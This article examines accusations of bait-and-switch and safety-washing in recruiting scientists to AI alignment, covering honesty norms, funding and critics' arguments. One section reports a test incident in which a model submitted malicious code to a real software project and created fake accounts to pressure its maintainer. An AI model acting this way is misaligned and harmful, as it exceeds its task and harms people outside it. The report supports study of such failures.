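# Charges of bait-and-switch and safety-washing in recruiting scientists to AI alignment

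## What it means to recruit scientists without asking them to believe in catastrophe

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, shapes a modern system's behaviour, and it can produce a system that scores well on the measure its developers chose but does badly at what they wanted. Alignment researchers try to prevent and detect such failures, and to keep people able to correct them. Recruiters often offer newcomers work in either interpretability or robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model between input and output. Robustness is the study of whether a model still behaves well on inputs unlike those in its training, including inputs that an attacker has designed to make it fail.

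Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe two broad routes to it. People could use AI for bioterrorism, cyberattacks or autonomous warfare, or the systems could become dangerous in their own right. The argument for the second is that better systems will act for longer without supervision, towards more distant goals. Some of those goals may conflict with human interests, if only because more resources help with almost any goal. Supporters of this argument point to existing systems whose training rewarded the wrong thing, or which learned a goal that led to the wrong behaviour in new settings.

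Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that covers human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Some philosophers think this difference matters enormously, because if future generations count as much as the present one, even a one per cent chance of extinction outweighs almost any present concern. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements, not observed frequencies, and that the calculations overwhelm claims nobody can convert into numbers, such as human rights. The objection is serious, but it does not apply to everyone who fears extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely within a lifetime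 can want to prevent it without making any calculation about the far future.

AI ethics researchers mainly study the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Risk-focused researchers work on AI safety mainly because they fear catastrophe. Many people fit neither group. An engineer may study robustness because self-driving cars crash, or interpretability out of curiosity. The groups' concerns also overlap, as when Müller and Spielkamp put present harms first but say they take long-term risks seriously.

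Writers often describe the divide as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and the answers can vary independently. For example, today's decision-making software might entrench inequality for generations, a long-term effect of near-term technology. The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important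 and feasible at the time. They advise researchers to state openly the beliefs and assumptions behind their priorities.

### One project, three pitches

Risk-agnostic framing means presenting alignment work so that a person can join it without believing in catastrophic risk. Suppose a recruiter wants to hire a neuroscientist who has spent years working out what an animal has seen from recordings of its neurons. The project is to build a lie detector for language models, a small program called a probe that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has published questions of this kind for outside scientists. AISI's *Interpretability*, for example, includes the questions of whether researchers can separate an intention to deceive from a representation of what is true, and whether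 detection methods carry over from weaker to stronger models.

The recruiter could present the project as a scientific puzzle. An experimenter can record every unit in a language model, rerun every trial and alter any signal, which is not possible with any animal. It is an open question how such a network keeps what it represents as true separate from what it outputs. All of this is accurate, but the recruiter has left out why the project studies lying rather than, say, grammar, and who wants the answer.

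Or the recruiter could describe a reliability problem. Hospitals and software firms use models that sometimes give fluent, false answers, and a detector could flag those answers. This tells the neuroscientist about a practical use and a kind of harm. But the recruiter has not mentioned the scale of harm that prompted the project, or the hope that the method will work on systems far more capable than today's.

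The recruiter could instead present the work as protection against loss of control. A system more capable than its overseers might behave well in every test while pursuing something else, and researchers could discover this only by examining its internals. With this pitch, the recruiter is open about the motive, but in a hurry may leave out that many scientists dispute the forecast and that the research has scientific and practical value even if the forecast is wrong.

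The first experiments could be identical under all three descriptions, but later ones might well differ. Someone drawn by the puzzle would follow whatever turned out most interesting, and someone drawn by reliability would spend much of the time on honest mistakes, which are not lies. Someone worried about control would train models to beat the detector, a problem on AISI's list. So the pitch can affect the research as well as the recruit's understanding of it.

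Risk-agnostic framing does not require silence about catastrophe, however. A recruiter can explain the fear and add that the neuroscientist need not share it.

### An agenda for mainstream machine learning

The early model of a safety agenda for people outside the risk-focused community came from six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took "accidents" as their subject, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

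- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (side effects).
- It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, though it can rarely ask anyone (scalable oversight).
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It cleans an office with the harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor (distributional shift).

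They also proposed experiments. One was to build a speech recogniser that reliably estimates its own uncertainty on noisy or accented speech, which a researcher could attempt without having a view on human extinction.

Amodei and colleagues note that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. In their opinion, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They present this as a methodological reason, not as a way to attract recruits. They also disclose the connection to the larger fear in the body of the paper, though not in the abstract. Under side effects, they discuss how to ensure that an agent does not stop a human from shutting it down. Near the end, they name a "futurist community" concerned with superintelligent AI and acknowledge that one of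 its organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already studied some of the same problems. They describe their own empirical work as likely to help against both short-term and long-term risks.

The paper reached well beyond the people who shared that fear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of its problems with real deployments and looks for difficulties that the original categories do not cover.

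### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It also promised another round in summer 2026, but later wrote on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme that year was unlikely and that other academic grants would follow.

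AISI's call for applications, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, is open about the danger but describes it in official language. It warns that unless alignment research advances, people may be unable to "fully understand or control" future systems, and that the consequences for global safety and security would be grave. AISI then sets two research questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These questions plainly assume that a future system might try. The guidance does not mention extinction, use the word "catastrophic", estimate a probability or give a date.

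AISI does not ask applicants to state their beliefs. It judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, usable results and the strength of the team, and it welcomes researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Applicants may explain, within a 500-word outline, why their problem matters to the fund's priorities. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that the institute has no preference between immediate and longer-term impact, and that work on data privacy qualifies if it bears on AI safety and security risks. A privacy researcher can therefore take part without fearing catastrophe, but has to connect the work to the funders' concerns. Shortlisted applicants also spend several weeks revising their proposals with an expert AISI assigns. If the funders steer scientists towards their own aims, this is a likely stage for it, but AISI describes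 the arrangement before anyone applies.

AISI's wording does shift with its audience. When it posted its research agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, it described one branch of the work, AI control, as a way "to prevent catastrophic outcomes". In its guidance for applicants, AISI uses milder language but still names loss of control. It published both texts openly, and the difference between them is one of emphasis.

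### Why recruiters look outside

One reason to recruit outsiders is that they have expertise that a background in the literature on AI catastrophe would not supply. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline so that readers can go straight to their own. Among the first grantees are the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems, including systems whose designers can make them forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which would make the resulting models easier to predict.

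Another reason is that alignment research developed largely outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about 25 years ago. Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley later brought the subject to academic audiences, but most academics long regarded it as fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

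Money and speed widened the gap between AI safety and academia. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford. Researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years were impatient with academic publishing. US federal agencies showed limited interest in alignment, so non-profits turned to private donors, many of them with ties to effective altruism. This movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, is a large source of money and people for AI safety. One such funder, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on groups concerned with transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which, if anything, makes the article's criticism of this world more telling.

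The criticism is that a small community whose members fund, employ and befriend one another can mistake agreement for truth. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of language by computer, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover known methods. Outside scientists could catch such errors, and their independence could make the results more credible. These scientists are also easier to approach than they used to be. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Recruiters presumably worry less now that mentioning the fear of catastrophe will make them look like cranks, which was one reason to leave it out.

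### Incidents as well as forecasts

Recruiters in 2026 can point to things that AI systems have done, whereas in 2016 they had to rely largely on thought experiments and small demonstrations. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under conditions that its *Incident Report* (2026) calls deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project. AISI (2026) reported in October that the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

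AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though less prominently than in Mythos 5. Anthropic's own replays showed a wider gap between Mythos 5 and other models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that from one point in the transcript Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

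A single incident with the safeguards off shows a capable system going beyond its limits and harming, or trying to harm, people outside its task. That is a failure of alignment by anyone's definition, though it cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. A scientist can find such failures worth studying without being convinced by any forecast of extinction. Such incidents therefore make it easier for recruiters to use risk-agnostic framing honestly, because the problem they describe is real whatever they privately fear.

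### Two charges

Some AI ethics researchers and other critics accuse recruiters of bait-and-switch. They say that technical problems such as interpretability serve as cover for an existential-risk agenda, so scientists join for one aim and end up serving another. Some risk-focused researchers object to dilution. They say that the term "alignment" is spreading to work that doesn't address the danger, which gives cover to safety-washing, the practice of presenting work or an organisation as doing more for AI safety than it does. Both charges raise the question of whether candour about one's real reasons for wanting the work done, including fear of catastrophe, drives scientists away or gives them grounds for trust.

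## When leaving out one's motive amounts to deception

A recruiter who describes the lie-detector project to the neuroscientist as a scientific puzzle, without mentioning the fear of catastrophe that motivates it, has said nothing false. The recruiter may still have been dishonest, depending on what they wanted the neuroscientist to believe and what the neuroscientist already believed.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

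*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Edwin Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying: telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Suppose the neuroscientist asks whether the project's funders are worried about human extinction, and the recruiter, who knows they are, answers, "No, they only want more reliable products." That answer is a lie even if the neuroscientist doesn't believe it. A recruiter who had misunderstood the funders and sincerely gave the same answer would be mistaken, but not lying.

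The recruiter could get the same result with a true sentence. In an example Mahon discusses, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend, Valentino, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement intended to mislead. A recruiter dodging the question about extinction might palter by replying, "Most of the people we fund work on things like medical software." This is not a lie on the traditional definition, but if it works, it is deception, because the recruiter has deliberately caused a false belief.

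Philosophers disagree about whether withholding a motive is deception. Suppose the recruiter says, "We'd like you to find out how a language model keeps what it represents as true separate from what it outputs," and the neuroscientist does not ask why. Staying silent about the motive can't be a lie, since a lie needs a statement. Mahon sets out the argument that it isn't deception either, because withholding information only leaves people ignorant, and someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from someone who thinks it is Riga. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* likewise separates withholding information from deception, which it defines roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. But Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose view Mahon also describes, think a person can deceive by omission, for instance by letting someone go on believing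 something false. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

Whether a recruiting sentence is deceptive can depend on what the listener already believes. A neuroscientist who has not thought about the funders' reasons merely lacks information. Another might assume that the funders are a software company's quality-control department. If the recruiter notices this mistake and keeps quiet because correcting it could lose the hire, the recruiter is relying on a false belief. On a strict definition this still isn't deception, since the recruiter did not cause the belief. But a broader definition that includes such cases seems more useful for judging recruiters, because the neuroscientist would have much the same complaint whether or not the recruiter caused the mistake.

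Nobody has to disclose every motive. The recruiter may also be hoping for a promotion, and the neuroscientist has no right to know that. A motive matters here if the recruit would want to consider it when deciding whether to join.

In 2022, Messinger and Critch proposed the "onion test" for people who want to keep some things private without misleading anyone. A person or organisation passes if each layer of what they disclose "hides but does not mislead" about the layer inside it. Someone who says they keep their health private passes if they later reveal that they have gout, but fails if they later reveal that they deal cocaine, because nothing in the outer layer hinted at a secret of that kind. A recruiter could pass by telling the neuroscientist that the funders also have worries about advanced AI that many scientists find far-fetched, and offering to explain them. The neuroscientist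 could decline the explanation and still work on the probe.

A vaguer hint might not be enough. One reviewer of *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* imagines someone who says only that they keep their finances private. One friend concludes that they are poor and starts paying for dinner, while another concludes that they are rich. "Our funders have wider interests" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could refer to profit or military contracts as easily as to extinction. Critch favours plain labels. In forum comments collected as *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, he recommends "AI x-safety" (the x stands for "existential") over "long-term AI safety", and suggests "large scale risk" for audiences who don't know the term.

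### What a bait-and-switch requires

The phrase "bait-and-switch" comes from retail. The US Federal Trade Commission's guides on the subject date from 1967 and were still in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, in 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Against Bait Advertising* (2014) defines bait advertising as "an alluring but insincere offer" of something the advertiser does not want to sell, made to switch customers to something else, usually at a higher price. A shop might advertise a cheap television, disparage it to everyone who comes in, and sell them an expensive one. Under *16 CFR Part 238*, telling customers the truth before they pay does not excuse a first contact "secured by deception".

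The charge of bait-and-switch applies to recruiters only if they offer a scientist one job and deliver another that the scientist would have refused. The retail rule is less strict, because a shop breaks it by making an insincere offer, even if the customer is happy with the more expensive television. Recruitment needs the stricter test because the accusation is that recruiters get people to do what they would otherwise have turned down, and a scientist who would gladly have taken either job has lost little by the switch.

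The retail definition is also a problem for the critics. A shop that baits customers does not want to sell the cheap television, whereas a funder who fears catastrophe normally does want the lie detector. Any switch would have to come afterwards.

Suppose first that the neuroscientist's project never changes. After three years the probe works moderately well, the papers are out, and the neuroscientist learns that the main funder expects AI to kill everyone. There has been no switch, because the neuroscientist did the work on offer. But the neuroscientist may still have a grievance, perhaps because they regard the funder's movement as a harmful distraction from present injustices and would not have lent their name to it. Their complaint is that the recruiter withheld the motive, or misled them if the recruiter gave a slanted answer. Calling this bait-and-switch misidentifies the wrong and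 invites the easy reply that the job was exactly as advertised.

Suppose an engineer joins a programme to make vision systems in self-driving cars more robust. After a year, the programme manager says the engineer's funding will be renewed only if they switch to studying whether language models resist being shut down. The engineer thinks this topic is science fiction and would never have left a previous job for it. All the conditions seem to hold, but whether the charge is correct depends on when the manager formed the plan. Funders often change their priorities, and if this one did so in good faith after the engineer arrived, the engineer has suffered a common misfortune in research. If the manager always meant to use the work on cars to draw the engineer into the other topic, the original offer was insincere and the charge is correct.

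The engineer might also have changed topic willingly. Many people come to take a risk seriously after working near those who worry about it, and a researcher who hears the arguments, agrees with them and asks to switch has not been wronged. The engineer would have refused when joining, but a year later made an informed choice. Whether this was persuasion or pressure depends on whether the engineer could have said no and kept the original project. Advance notice, such as AISI gives of its revision stage, also helps.

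The hardest case is a statistician recruited to measure how often language models conceal their own mistakes. An advocacy group then cites the results in a campaign to halt the training of more capable models. The statistician thinks a halt would do great harm. Ordinarily this is not a bait-and-switch, because anyone may cite published science and researchers do not get a veto over its uses. It becomes one if the recruiter was already planning the campaign, commissioned the measurements to supply it, and knew that the statistician would object. The charge is stronger still if the campaign counts everyone on the programme among the "hundreds of scientists working to prevent extinction". The statistician agreed to do a technical job and is now presented as endorsing the campaign, even though the work itself has not changed.

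### Agreeing on the work and not on the reasons

Recruiters can argue that people who disagree about fundamentals work together constantly, and that leaving the disagreement aside is a decent way to do it. This is a better defence than claiming that they said nothing false.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this practice in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges can sign the same judgment that a firm must compensate an injured worker, one because fairness demands it and the other because compensation encourages firms to prevent accidents. Sunstein regards such agreements as a source of social stability and as a way for people with different convictions to show one another respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict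 and Legal Agreement*, open with a passage about people who agree on practical aims although they "differ in their ultimate standard", and suggest that the same thing happens in many parts of life outside the law.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy. They wanted scholars who worry about present harms and scholars who worry about advanced AI to support some of the same policies. They argue that such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is rules against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that cannot tell true from false is worse off on either view. Another is norms about publishing research that others could misuse, which some people want in order to protect vulnerable groups from abuse, and others because they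 fear the open development of very advanced systems. Stix and Maas also cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who largely agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

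Hiring differs from building a policy coalition, but the same argument easily applies. The neuroscientist wants to know how networks represent truth and the funder wants to prevent a catastrophe, but both want the probe, so neither has to persuade the other. If the funder required recruits to share its forecast, the project would lose the independent people it was looking for. On this view, a recruiter who doesn't mention extinction is treating the neuroscientist as a colleague whose own reasons are good enough.

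The defence assumes that each side can know the other's reasons. The scholars whom Stix and Maas had in mind publish theirs, so anyone who joins such a coalition knows, or can quickly learn, why the others are there. This requires less than full candour. The judges need not explain their theories of justice to each other, so long as each knows that the other may have a different one and could ask. But when a recruiter conceals the fear of catastrophe, the recruit doesn't know that they disagree, and so hasn't agreed to set the disagreement aside. It is hard to see this as mutual respect when only the recruiter knows that they are compromising.

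A recruit who doesn't know the funder's motive is also less able to foresee trouble. Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorised agreements can be brittle, because the parties may not know where their agreement stops. The engineer found out where it stopped when the contract came up for renewal. Someone who had known why the funder cared about robustness could have guessed that it might soon lose interest in self-driving cars, and could have asked for a longer contract.

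Whether leaving out a motive deceives depends largely on how specific the agreement is. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) notes that agreement on a general aspiration whose meaning remains unclear can conceal large-scale disagreement about particular cases. Stix and Maas similarly worry that vague principles give the appearance of agreement without settling what anyone should do. "Let's make AI safe" is such an aspiration. An agreement to build a certain probe, test it on certain models and publish the results, whatever they are, makes a later surprise much less likely.

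### The argument from academic custom

Defenders can also say that academics often describe the same work differently to different audiences. A biologist studying how worms age will mention dementia to a medical charity, evolution to a department seminar and neither to a lab technician. One participant in an online discussion of AI safety research compared its habits to those of psychologists who want to understand the nature of the mind but can only afford to test twenty undergraduates. Safety researchers likewise cannot test a future catastrophe, so they run a small experiment on a current model and mention the catastrophe as motivation, a convention that academics understand and take into account when they read the work.

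The custom of giving only some of one's motives is a real defence if the audience expects it. Messinger and Critch say that passing the onion test depends partly on what the audience expects. People who expect a selective account of someone's motives will not mistake it for a complete one, so they form no false belief and are not deceived.

An outsider to AI safety may not share this expectation, however. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky suggests that people can have very different ideas of normal honesty without realising it, and that perceived violations can then escalate into conflict. A neuroscientist knows academic conventions and has probably written optimistic grant applications, but scientists mostly inflate their motives. They attach a modest experiment to a grand purpose, and their colleagues learn to discount the purpose. The psychologists with their twenty undergraduates do this,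 as does the safety researcher who mentions catastrophe in the introduction to a paper about a small model. A recruiter who talks about reliability and keeps quiet about extinction does the opposite, and a scientist used to discounting grand claims has no habit of looking for a fear that nobody mentioned.

The custom therefore excuses less than it seems to, and how much it excuses also depends on the date. In 2016 a neuroscientist could easily have read an advertisement for robustness research without connecting it to fears that AI could end the world. In 2026 many would guess the connection, because safety is a fashionable subject in universities and newspapers have covered the link. A recruiter can now more reasonably assume that a scientist who does not ask either knows or does not mind. That assumption is still risky with someone from a distant field, and the recruiter can check it with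 one sentence.

### Starting with what nobody disputes

Some people have recommended a more ambitious approach, which aims to change what recruits believe. In a small survey that Vael Gates and Collin Burns published in 2022, machine-learning researchers tended to prefer technical introductions to AI safety over philosophical ones. One commenter on the survey saw merit in starting with the least controversial ideas, which would fit a researcher's existing views and begin to imply things the researcher had not considered. A few months or a year later, the researcher might be more willing to hear the case for existential risk, or might even have arrived at it independently.

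Another commenter found this frightening, because a technique for making conclusions feel natural works as well for false conclusions as for true ones. The commenter feared that the community would start choosing arguments because they persuade and stop caring whether they were true. The commenter later added that people won over by bad arguments were unlikely to do useful alignment research, and that a movement that recruited this way would fill up with people who reason badly.

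The first commenter answered that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue. Sceptics were welcome to use the same method in reverse, the commenter said, and if everyone did, the truest arguments ought to win. The commenter also argued that guiding people's attention to a topic was more respectful than pushing them to a conclusion, since they might find a mistake and disagree. This largely satisfied the critic. A third participant then argued that catastrophe might be too close for scruples about truth. The first commenter rejected this too, and so was closer to the critic than it had seemed.

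In agreeing, they overlook that people can use their freedom to disagree with a line of thought much better if they know where it is meant to lead. A researcher who knows that a series of mild essays is leading to an argument about human extinction can check each step with that in mind, as a shopper does with a salesman's pitch. One who doesn't know may accept several premises with less scrutiny. The commenter who invited sceptics to try the method in reverse had just described how it works, and so would have had this advantage.

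The approach also tends to treat a scientist's doubts as a problem of presentation. A comment on the same survey, *Do you plan on doing any research into the cruxes of disagreement*, objects to presuming that the arguments are correct and only the framing needs work. It recommends finding out why knowledgeable researchers have different priorities. A recruiter who never mentions catastrophe won't hear the neuroscientist's reasons for doubting it, some of which might be good. Advocates of *deep honesty*, which means explaining what one believes instead of trying to persuade, accept that it is risky but think it can produce better outcomes and deeper trust.

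### What an accuser would have to show

To establish that a recruiter deceived someone, a critic needs facts about both people:

- What the recruiter said, including any answers to direct questions. Advertisements, emails and application guidance can settle this. Silence on one web page proves little if the next page explains everything.
- What the recruiter was trying to make the recruit believe. Internal strategy documents are the best evidence. That a recruiter fears catastrophe does not show any intention to hide it.
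- What the recruit believed on joining, whether the recruiter knew it to be false, and how easily the recruit could have found out. Interviews help here, although people who have since fallen out with an employer may remember more innocence than they had.
- Whether the truth would have changed the recruit's decision. This is the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun the hiring. Surveys of how scientists react to talk of extinction give indirect evidence at best.

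To support a charge of bait-and-switch, the critic also has to show that the work changed, or that someone used the recruit's results or name for a purpose outside the original offer, and that the recruiter intended this from the start. It also matters how much the recruit would have lost by refusing. A charge against alignment recruiters in general, rather than one careless or cynical recruiter, needs either a good number of such cases or a policy that would produce them.

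## The charge from AI ethics researchers: texts and fieldwork

People who accuse alignment recruiters of bait-and-switch usually make several other complaints at the same time, and they often offer evidence for one as though it proved the rest. There are at least four separate claims:

- Recruiters hide their motives. They conceal from scientists that they fear catastrophe, or that they belong to a movement that does.
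- Money steers research. Donors who fear catastrophe determine what scientists study, because researchers go where the grants are.
- Talk of extinction distracts. It draws attention and funds away from harms that AI is already causing.
- Recruiters borrow present harms. Their real concern is extinction, but they bring up discrimination or disinformation to win support for work that will do little about either.

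Only the claim about hidden motives supports a charge of bait-and-switch. A donor can steer a field openly by offering a large prize for work on a topic and explaining why the topic matters. Borrowing harms comes closer to deception, but a recruiter who mentions discrimination misleads nobody if the work reduces it. The claims about hidden motives and distraction are also in tension, since talk of extinction can distract only people who hear it. A critic can hold both by saying that the movement frightens politicians while reassuring scientists, but then has to show that the two audiences hear different things.

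### Gebru's essay

The best-known version of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who by her own account lost her job at Google over a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Wired published her *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* on 30 November 2022, just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors.

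Gebru starts by noting that many effective altruists had concluded that the most pressing problem in the world was stopping a future AI from exterminating humanity. The movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, put technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommended careers. Billionaires who shared this concern funded work on it. According to Gebru, most of the $704 million Anthropic had raised came from donors in the movement.

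Some of Gebru's examples concern recruitment directly. The movement gave "community building grants" for recruiting on major college campuses, and its chapters wrote curricula and taught classes on AI safety at universities such as Stanford. A forthcoming safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline. The sponsor was the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, whose team had resigned two weeks earlier.

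From this she infers that funding has set the field's research priorities. She therefore finds it unsurprising that AI researchers promise a glorious future while their products harm marginalised people now. She blames the movement for a race to build ever larger language models, which companies present as a step towards "beneficial" general AI.

Little of this criticism concerns concealment. Gebru could name the workshop's sponsor because the organisers advertised it. She mentions no student or scientist who signed up for one thing and ended up doing another. She does accuse companies of something like safety-washing, by selling harmful products under the name of safety, but the people misled would mostly be customers and governments.

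Gebru's claim about money is more convincing for research topics than for the industry as a whole. A $100,000 prize will surely get people to write papers on whatever it rewards. It is much harder to show that donors who feared catastrophe caused the race to build large models, because companies also had commercial reasons to join it. Gebru treats an investment in Anthropic and a prize for a workshop paper as parts of one project, although only the investment paid for building AI systems.

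The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru, argues in a discussion with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the founders of the leading AI companies took the idea of superhuman AI from the same circles that produced AI safety. This supplies a missing step in the charge, since Torres thinks there would almost certainly be no AI race without those circles. Even if Torres is right, this explains why the companies exist but not what anyone said to scientists.

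Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also think that funding influences the field's research. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Transformer, he has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which traces a neural network's behaviour to its parts, "misguided", and has attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics took up the subject because students needed supervisors. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Neither account describes deception, because scientists who change topic to follow grants know why they are doing it, even if their science may be worse as a result.

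The first replies to Gebru's Wired essay were unimpressive, and neither identified a false statement in it. Someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, and proposed a database of "misinformation" about effective altruism in large news outlets. One commenter opposed the idea because they thought careful readers would ignore such bad-faith attacks, while an organised campaign of rebuttal would make the movement look like Scientology. The poster partly agreed and suggested restricting access to the database.

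Another commenter took the argument more seriously, accepting Gebru's academic work on how current systems harm marginalised communities. This commenter would not have minded if companies had withdrawn large language models from public use, but thought Gebru was wrong to conclude that investors' financial interests had captured safety research. The commenter suggested that the best way to disprove this would be to work on the problems she raised, including AI's carbon footprint, propaganda and the exploitation of people who produce training data. The suggestion is generous, but a movement that took up these problems mainly to disarm a critic would be borrowing harms in the sense that critics complain of.

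### A study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, has examined the same world more systematically. She began in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which lists them as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their paper, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is roughly the set of habits by which a group produces and judges knowledge.

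The researchers wanted to know how people build and maintain the AI safety community. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, an interview for a philosophy podcast, Ahmed explains that they started by looking at the FTX Future Fund. They then analysed four channels through which the community grows and spreads its ideas:

- Online community-building, which includes forums and careers advice. Newcomers read a small canon of books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and look for work on specialised job boards. Ahmed found that they came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics.
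- Forecasting. Members try to predict how AI will develop. Ahmed also describes polling organisations within the community that measure how many people expect AI to kill everyone, and pass the figures to journalists and policymakers.
- Research papers. Members often post their work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.
- Prize competitions, in which donors offer money for answers to questions that the donors choose.

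In a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed argued that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Someone who comes for the companionship may stay to enter a contest, and the winning entry gives the others something to discuss.

Papers and prizes matter most for outside scientists, because they can reach a physicist who has never visited a forum. How much the physicist learns from them can vary greatly. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Nobody could sensibly enter without learning what the funder believed, and presumably a good enough refutation could have won. (After FTX collapsed, Beckstead wrote that entrants were very unlikely to receive the money.) The NeurIPS best-paper awards were probably different, because a researcher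 could compete with ordinary technical work and might learn nothing about the sponsor beyond its name.

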